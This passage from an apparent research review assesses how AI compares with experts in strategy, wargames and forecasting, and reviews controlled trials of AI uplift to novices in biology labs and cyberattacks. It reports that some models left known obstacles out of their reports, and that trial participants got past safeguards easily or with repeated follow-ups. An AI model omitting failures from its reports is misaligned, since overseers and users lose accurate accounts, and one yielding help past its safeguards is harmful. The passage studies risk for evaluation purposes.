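Models met 58% of the requirements to repeat what the documents stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and only 33% of those that required a judgement found in none of the documents. They were much better at stating the limits on an operation (72%) than at identifying what the commander would still need to know (31%). About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners". That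 phrase isn't false, so an examiner listening for errors could easily miss the omission.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test any human planners, because a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief. The scores therefore don't show whether AI is above or below expert level. A human team might get 90% of the items right, or 55% if it disagreed with the people who wrote the rubric about what matters.

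Such disagreement is likely. Four qualified planners independently marked the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge marked all the briefs in the main results, and it agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. A stricter comparison set each planner in turn against the majority of the other three, and the planner's kappa averaged 0.52 and the AI judge's 0.46. The AI judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one planner, although a single planner's marks are not very reliable.

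The scores may also understate what the models can do. Removing the word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.08. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its briefs, and without those briefs its score would have been level with Claude Opus 5's.

### Results in a business simulation

A simulation scores decisions by their simulated results, so nobody has to judge how good the plan sounds. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used Back Bay Battery, a teaching exercise in which a manager divides a research budget between an established battery technology and a new one over eight periods. They tested 34 models in hundreds of runs and disguised the names in the exercise, in case the models had read about it. They compared the models' results with past results from 249 MBA students at a leading US business school.

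The best models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat the students' average. All four date from around early 2025. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

This result depends on how the researchers defined success, which was a score combining total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final period. The later models might have looked good on profit alone. The combined score makes sense for an exercise about long-term investment, but a company short of cash could reasonably prefer the strategy that scored worse.

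The human baseline is also fairly weak for a claim about experts, because it is only the average performance of MBA students, who are not experienced executives. GPT-5 and its contemporaries still did worse than this average, which suggests that better scores in mathematics or coding don't guarantee better strategy. The result doesn't show whether models released during 2026 have the same weakness.

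*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) also objects that simulations have known payoffs, so they don't test foresight about truly uncertain outcomes. The player in Back Bay Battery doesn't know how the market will respond, but the designers do, because they wrote the rules. A model could learn what such exercises usually reward and do well without being able to anticipate a real market.

### Wargame questions and human groups

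*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, compares AI with people at several levels of skill. Its 1,208 questions are drawn from records of matches on a wargaming platform. The researchers recruited about 150 people, from beginners with some knowledge of game theory to national-level players and military strategy instructors. They tested a different set of models on each of the benchmark's three parts.

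| Ability tested | Human scores | AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the battlefield | All participants 79.9 | Doubao-v1 58.2, Qwen-VL-Max 44.0, GLM-4V 27.0, Qwen-VL-Plus 26.4 |
| Predicting the opponent | Professional 85.7, elite 85.5, general 77.9 | DeepSeek R1 49.1, Qwen3 47.9, DeepSeek V3 45.9 |
| Choosing a course of action | Elite 92.3, expert 80.7, average 45.0 | GPT-4.1 60.0, Claude 3.7 56.9, Qwen 2.5 VL 51.1, Gemini 2.5 30.0 |

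The skilled human groups led on all three parts, but three of the four models beat the average human group at choosing a course of action. Whether AI looks better or worse than humans in this table therefore depends on which part and which human group is used for the comparison.

All of these models are from mid-2025 or earlier, so the gaps don't show how current models compare. The scoring of the last part is also open to question. The main judge was Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which is from the same family as one of the models tested. It didn't rank that model first, but Yin and colleagues don't report how its scores compared with human experts' scores.

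It is also easier to test a model by asking it questions about a match than by having it play one, but Yin and colleagues built an agent that played. A model from the company Zhipu made the plans, and fixed rules turned them into moves. The agent won about 41% of the time on average across 16 scenarios. Its opponents were demonstration programs, so the results don't show how it would do against people.

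The average doesn't show how much the agent's results depended on the side it played. In one scenario, it won none of its games against the red program and all of them against the blue one, for an average of 50%. That scenario probably favoured one side so heavily that the players hardly mattered. A fair test needs both players to take both sides many times, against varied opponents, which would be slow and expensive with human experts.

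### When an AI is the referee

Evaluators can run more games if an AI also decides whether each move succeeds, but then a different ruling can change the result. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often this happens by having AI judges rule again on 378 actions from nine games with scripted players, keeping the dice rolls fixed.

The judge's freedom affected the consistency of outcomes more than the choice of judge model did. A second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judge started from a rulebook and could adjust its answer, and 14% to 16% when it had complete freedom. Switching to another judge model added only about three percentage points to the share of changed outcomes, and with nine games even that difference is uncertain.

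Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went in one direction and 16 in the other. Such reversals therefore matter much less for an overall success rate than for a conclusion that depends on a few events. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings. If each had an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run, the chance that at least one would change would be about 91% (1 − 0.85¹⁵).

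Epstein's paper is a preprint and doesn't measure which rulings were correct. A judge that follows a bad rulebook closely would be very consistent and often wrong.

### Forecasting, where events supply the answer

Forecasts can be scored against what actually happened, so they don't need a judge. The standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

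The toughest human baseline is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They still led on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, in the standings that the Forecasting Research Institute published in October 2025. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so GPT-4.5 had closed about 88% of the gap between that score and the superforecasters' score. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and far stronger models have followed, so these results don't show whether superforecasters are still ahead.

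AI has already beaten less select groups of people. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports on a contest to predict the results of 30 crowdfunding projects that were still live, so a model could not have memorised the results. But thirty projects of one kind are a narrow sample, and an AI that predicts crowdfunding well might be much worse at predicting wars.

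A good forecaster is not necessarily a good strategist, either. Unlike a crowdfunding campaign, a rival company or an enemy commander may change course to make a prediction wrong. A strategist also has to work out which questions to ask, while a forecaster is given them. The Taiwan omission in the War College exercise was a failure to ask the right question, and a Brier score wouldn't have shown it.

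### Blinded comparison, and what a tie means

Blinded pairwise comparison is probably the fairest way to use judges when no later event will show how good the work was. A professional and an AI each do the same task, and an expert in that occupation picks the better result without knowing which is which. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) uses this method for work from 44 occupations. GDPval isn't a strategy benchmark, but its method would suit staff papers and business plans. The method would also have dealt with two of the War College pilot's main problems, because the experts don't know which work is the AI's and always have human work to compare it with.

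GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. If they had to choose one of the two results, they would agree 50% of the time by choosing at random. Their agreement would then be (0.71 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The planners in MA-Bench had the same kappa.

The effect on a claimed tie is easiest to see in a simple model. Assume that one result is always truly better and that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

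*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. An AI whose work was never better than the professional's would therefore still win about 18% of the comparisons, because the experts would sometimes choose wrongly. If its work was truly better a quarter of the time, it would win about 34%. Disagreement between experts pulls every result towards 50% and makes the AI look closer to professionals than it is. The same error would also hide part of its lead if it were ahead.

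If the experts were guessing, every AI would tie with every professional at 50%. A tie is therefore an achievement only if the experts can tell good work from bad, and 71% agreement suggests that they often can. Any report of a tie should include the agreement rate.

OpenAI reported the combined rate of wins and ties, which was just under half for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study. A model can score 50% on this measure by winning 35% of its comparisons and tying 15%, even though it loses the other 50% and so loses considerably more often than it wins. If wins and losses were equal, the AI would match a typical professional in the sample, not the best one, because two professionals chosen at random would also split their comparisons evenly on average.

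### Which strategy claims the evidence allows

The best-supported claim is that leading models can explain strategic ideas well enough for War College faculty to give them passing grades. Showing that they do this as well as the college's students would require examiners to grade both without knowing which was which.

The evidence is enough to describe what models do well and badly when planning according to doctrine, but not to compare them with experts. Models pick up most of the headline points but miss many of the judgements that the documents only imply. A small set of briefs written by human planners would be enough to turn the MA-Bench scores into a rough comparison.

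Expert equivalence would be easiest to prove in forecasting, because predictions can be checked against what happened. AI has beaten people in at least one live contest. Showing that AI matches the best human forecasters would require testing a current model on a large number of questions that superforecasters also answer.

Very little evidence supports the claim that a general-purpose language model can beat skilled people at strategy in live play. WGSR-Bench tested older models on questions about matches, and its one playing agent lost more often than it won against simple programs. Specialised systems have beaten human experts at chess, Go and StarCraft II, but they trained on enormous numbers of games with fixed rules. Nobody can replay a war or a market millions of times to train an AI.

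## Trials that measure uplift in people

To find out whether an AI helps people, researchers have to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. The results so far are mixed. Novices with AI did far better than those without it on written biology problems. But the largest laboratory trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, and most of the differences in the main cyber trial were not significant either. All three trials used models released by August 2025, which are now several generations old.

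### How a controlled trial works

In a controlled uplift trial, participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. If they could choose, those who chose the AI might be more motivated or better with computers, and might have done better even without it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so any gap between the groups' results comes from either the AI or luck.

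The comparison group normally has internet access. A novice can already find papers, videos and step-by-step guides with a search engine, so a trial that compared AI with no resources at all would overstate how much the AI adds.

Researchers also choose the main outcome before the trial starts, usually by registering it. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report the most impressive one. If an AI had no effect and a team tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

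The trial also needs enough participants. Its power is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Again write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the chances of success without and with the AI. For 90% power, in a test at the 5% level that looks only for improvement, each group needs roughly

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

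people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, planned their laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. The formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. Because the difference is squared, halving the expected effect makes the required trial about four times as large.

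### Written biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, participants could use several leading models from early to mid-2025 and compare the models' answers. Without it, they had only the internet.

With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. From a starting accuracy of 5%, it corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%. Even the low end would be a substantial improvement, although most answers would still be wrong.

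| Task set | Novices with AI | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human pathogen test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average AI alone 41.1% |
| Molecular biology test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best AI alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best AI alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | Best AI alone 21.1% |
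| Long-form virology | 53.4% | Novices without AI 58.2% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The experts worked without AI, so this doesn't show that novices would match experts who had the same tools. The comparison also wasn't randomized, so other differences between novices and experts could have affected the result.

The novices often did worse than the AI working alone. Part of the gap on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench arises because the table shows the best model, which novices couldn't easily identify. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check its answers, and some of them presumably replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat every model,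 but this result is weaker evidence because a few participants found some of the questions in full online.

AI made no measurable difference on the long-form virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that removing the need to search for it removed much of what AI could contribute. If they are right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has. They had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

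The trial randomly assigned only the 47 people who did the long tasks. Ten other people without a science or technology background answered all the short questions, alternating between AI and no AI on successive tasks. Comparing each person with themselves controls for ability, but it makes most of the table depend on ten people. Most of the people on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a tedious web search.

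Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past its safeguards, based on written responses that gave no sign of difficulty. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had all said it was easy.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI helps novices with physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

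Almost nobody who ran or marked the trial knew which participants had AI. Two staff members collected the samples and mixed them before assessment, and the assessors saw only codes. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level. Such a late change would normally be suspicious, but they made it before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour the AI group.

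The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the completion rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raised it to about 17%.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because the tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 90% power requires about 350 people per group. Eight weeks of supervised laboratory work for 700 people would be very expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, found that the leading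 obstacles to research with people were lack of time, funding and access to participants.

The result does rule out the effect the trial was designed to detect. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 13% for the true completion rate, far below the 40.4% that Hong and colleagues had assumed for novices with AI.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. These estimates suggest a modest benefit but don't establish one. The analysis was added after low completion rates had made the main comparison uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a result planned in advance.

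AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). But excluding dropouts partly undoes the random assignment, since different kinds of people may drop out of each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter standard of *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims, which neither result meets.

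People with AI also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI increasingly doubted that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

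### A second look at one step

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* challenges, for one of the tasks, an obvious explanation for these results, that novices lacked the hands-on skill to carry out the AI's advice. The November 2026 paper, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, compares participants' conversations with the AI against their laboratory notebooks. It focuses on choosing the right combination of supplied materials, a step that needed no manual skill.

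The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step because their requests included the correct materials. But many of them had also requested other items, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method.

| People in the AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
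| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. The original count implied that 44 of the 48 had chosen correctly, so poor hands-on skill alone could explain their failures. The reanalysis lowers that number to 17. The other 31 had an approach that could not have worked however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of this to incorrect advice from the models.

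But it doesn't show that those 31 people would have succeeded with better advice. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, some might still have failed because of a mistake at the bench. People who recognised the right approach may also have been more careful workers, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the others. With only 29 people, the true rate could be from about 26% to 59%. Bad advice can also spoil a later step, so the remaining 17 failures weren't necessarily due to poor lab technique.

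The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it can't produce a new estimate of uplift either. The internet group completed this task slightly more often and may have made the same mistakes. An estimate would require checking the internet group's notebooks in the same way.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They reasonably conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. However, they are predicting uplift in people from tests of models, and earlier predictions made this way did not match the 2025 result.

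### Ten people and the case against significance tests

A smaller study had more encouraging results for AI help, but far too few participants to be sure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. They had two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

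On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the intended product for three of the four and two of the three. With seven successes in total, the AI group would finish ahead half the time even if AI made no difference. Even a result of five against two would not have been significant at the 5% level.

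Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes don't show what they could have done without that help. Some of it was advice on how to question the AI, which a novice at home would not get.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect a detailed record of which mistakes people make at each step and how the AI contributes. In early trials of their procedure, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, a specific weakness that a pass rate would not identify.

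One proposal is to base the size of the AI group on the chance that a determined attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, to catch uplift that happens 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no such case (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The argument for detailed observation is strong, but studies still need to allow for luck. A description can explain how AI helped one person without showing that people with AI do better overall. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But developers come close to needing one when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, which avoids a crude verdict of "significant" or "not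 significant" and still shows how much of the effect could be luck.

The Los Alamos study also shows how hard it is to choose a suitable task. The researchers wanted one that almost nobody could complete without AI, to leave the most room for improvement, but three of the five controls completed it. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because almost nobody in either group completed their core sequence. A useful task has to be hard without AI and achievable with it, and researchers can't know which tasks meet both conditions until they try them on people.

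### Controlled evidence on cyber

There is very little controlled evidence on cyber uplift, and most of it comes from one trial. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 participants, about half of whom had AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish.

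Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. If novices made up half the participants and their completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the result would be consistent with no effect.

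Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation, rather than helping with every step. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these speedups are not statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

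Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the effect of models with their safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues turned the safety classifiers off. An attacker with an unrestricted model might get more help than these participants did.

These results soon became dated. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting its models carry out tasks on a computer, using models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although people with 2025 chatbots had failed to solve some of them in eight hours. RAND concludes that anyone who can install the software could now do the same. This is plausible because its staff used simple prompts and intervened only when the program hung. But they did not give the software to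 a group of novices, so the test measured what the AI can do rather than uplift.

Other cyber studies compare people with and without AI but don't assign it at random. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of one of its two authors, a student who started with no hacking experience, over almost a year. It compares her performance using an AI system with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same competition challenges. Schachner and Wachter conclude that AI made it easier to get started, which agrees with the RAND trial, but with only one participant, the effect of the AI can't be separated from that of practice.

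IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The uneven group sizes suggest that teams chose whether to use AI, and the beginners who used it may have been weaker to start with. The RAND trial is less prone to this problem, but it offers only tentative evidence for the opposite pattern, that novices gain most.

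### What practitioners find difficult

People who run uplift trials describe problems that a larger sample would not fix. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on mid-2025 interviews with 16 of them about 16 studies, including six on biology. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the public record may differ from what developers have found internally.

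Unlike a drug, a model can change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues identify nine difficulties and class only this one as specific to language models. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so their result is an average over a changing set of models, most of them older than GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also added a new model halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Researchers can fix the versions at the start, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises, but real users may already have abandoned those models by the time the trial ends.

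Control groups increasingly have access to AI as well. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers have to block these answers or tell participants how to avoid them. If a fraction *c* of the controls use AI and benefit as much as the AI group, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its true size. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 controls admitted occasionally using AI outside the sessions. Even if those four had benefited as much as the AI group, a true difference of 20 points would have appeared as about 19. In a workplace where half the controls used AI, it would appear as 10.

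Strict blocking solves this problem, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI, as the control group must. An internet-only group represents conditions before chatbots well, and that is roughly the baseline OpenAI uses for help to novices. A comparison with this group can't show how much a new model adds for someone who already has last year's. Measuring that would require a control group with the older model, and probably a larger trial, because the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than that between a model and none.

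Participants also know whether they have AI, since a chatbot has no convincing placebo. People without it may feel disadvantaged and give up early, while people with it may try harder because they expect to succeed. Blinding the assessors, as the laboratory trial did, can't correct for this.

User skill varies widely too, and it changes as people get used to AI. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Even so, some people in the AI group hardly used the AI, and 40% never gave it an image. Heavier users were not significantly more successful, so using it more does not seem to have been enough. Paskov and colleagues list better training as one remedy, although a trial of well-trained users would no longer represent ordinary novices.

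An average can also hide large gains for a few people. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 6% to 60% for one user in 20 and does nothing for the rest. The average success rate rises to only 8.7%, and a group of 77 would contain about four of the users who benefit. A trial of that size would almost certainly show no significant effect, even though those users are the ones that someone worried about misuse would want to find.

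## From task performance to real-world uplift

AI models began to outscore virologists in early 2025, but METR (2026) notes that it was unclear then whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trials since then have tested only models that are now old. Anyone estimating what people can do with a current model therefore has to infer it from the model's test results, and that inference depends on much more than the score.

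### Five premises

To get from "the AI matches experts on these tasks" to "people can now do more harm", the argument needs at least five premises:

1. The tasks cover the steps that stop people from causing harm.
2. A user obtains what the AI can produce.
3. Success on paper or in a simulation carries over to practice.
4. Lack of expertise is what holds people back, rather than lack of materials, money or intent.
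5. Safeguards do not remove the help.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation understates the strength of the argument, because a premise can be partly true, in which case the AI still provides some uplift, though less than its score suggests. A false premise also doesn't prove that the AI is harmless, since the AI may help people in ways the tests didn't measure.

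### Do the tests cover the steps that stop people?

Biology benchmarks mostly test knowledge of experiments and reasoning about them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that assessments of new technology focus on the first stage of a weapons programme, designing a biological agent. Each later stage requires different skills, and failure at any of them can ruin the project.

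Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes a similar objection with a numerical example. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole project has about a 0.8% chance (0.5⁷). If an AI raises two of those steps to 90%, the project's chance roughly triples, to about 2.5%, but almost every attempt still fails.

This arithmetic assumes that the steps are equally hard and that people get one try at each. With three independent tries per step, each step would succeed 87.5% of the time and the whole project 39% of the time. The hardest step can also matter far more than the others. If six steps each have a 90% chance of success and the seventh has 5%, an AI that raises only the seventh to 50% increases the project's chance from under 3% to about 27%. A test of a single step can therefore be very informative if that step is where people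 get stuck.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, is one of two recent benchmarks meant to test AI closer to where laboratory work goes wrong. It gave AI agents the records of real research up to the point where a laboratory had to choose its next step. Across 20 such decisions, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria are based on what the laboratory actually decided, so a good scientist with a different plan might lose marks too.

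OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces the other benchmark, which has 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw data. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because older ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

Cyber tests cover the relevant steps better than biology tests do, because an attack takes place on computers and a cyber range links the steps together. They mostly leave out the work around the attack, such as choosing a worthwhile target and making money from it. An attacker could get help with that work from the same AI or from a criminal partner, so this gap matters less than the stages missing from biology tests.

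Strategy tests measure how well an AI analyses a situation or explains a plan, but even a good plan can fail because of badly trained troops or an unreliable ally. Better planning is most useful to those who already have the means to act on it, so these tests are better evidence of uplift for governments and large companies than for individuals.

### Does the user get what the AI can produce?

In the trial on written biology problems, novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored about 16 points below o3, a leading model of the time.

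Users get less help from an AI when they ask vague questions, overlook the useful part of an answer or trust a wrong one. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little chance of noticing such errors, so an AI that is right 80% of the time may be much less useful to a novice than to someone who can recognise when it is wrong.

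This premise matters less when an AI can act alone. A person who only has to state a goal has much less need to ask good questions or follow the answers, so the AI's own score is a better guide to what the two can achieve together. In RAND's test, for example, Claude Code solved cyber challenges with simple prompts. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber also concerns what a model can do without human guidance, so OpenAI can judge whether a model has reached it without testing any users.

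Testing in biology hasn't gone as far in this direction. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of harmless laboratory work in simulation and recover from its own mistakes, with no steering once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a malicious individual is unlikely to have. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or obtained the materials for one.

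Even someone who hands over the whole job has to judge whether the AI has finished it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog commentary on the models' system card, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An expert might ask about an obstacle missing from the report, but a novice might go ahead with work that had already failed.

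The same problem arises in strategy, as when War College players trusted Donovan's flawed plan. People who can't spot a bad plan may do worse with AI than without it.

### Does success on paper carry over to practice?

Scale AI, whose researchers worked on the trial of written biology problems, notes that the participants would still have had to turn their knowledge into action in a laboratory. Biosecurity specialists disagree about how hard that is, and the dispute is mostly about tacit knowledge.

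Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers tacit knowledge a central barrier, citing the history of state programmes. The Soviet Union sent a factory in Kazakhstan extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, but the factory still took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them, and they needed three further years to adapt the process to local conditions. If a state's own specialists could not work from detailed instructions alone, a novice with instructions from an AI would seem to have little chance.

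She argues that some knowledge belongs to a team, with no single member having all of it, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. This goes beyond the claim that some skills are hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes the related argument that individuals acquire muscle memory and sense memory through hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" groups easy skills with hard ones, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. Their essay for SecureBio, written with four colleagues, estimates how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

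| Laboratory skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Part of the essay's evidence that the basic skills can be learned is that 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. This is good evidence about students with teachers and equipment, but weaker about someone working alone and in secret.

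The dispute depends on another claim in the essay, that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, the Soviet example is much less relevant, because a small group wouldn't need to reproduce an industrial weapons programme. But a detailed public defence of the claim would be dangerous, so outsiders can't easily check it. They have to weigh the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience against a historical record of programmes that struggled.

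Only about 6% of novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, but this result does not settle the debate. Some people took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge matters, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Their reanalysis supports the second explanation for many of the failures on one task, but not all of them.

Both sides agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire, so the important question for AI risk is whether an AI can supply it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it can't, because users without enough initial knowledge can't tell good advice from bad, and even experts have to test the advice in a laboratory. But a user can describe a failed experiment to an AI and get a suggestion that takes local conditions into account, which a written protocol can't provide. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that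 information and communications technology had already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

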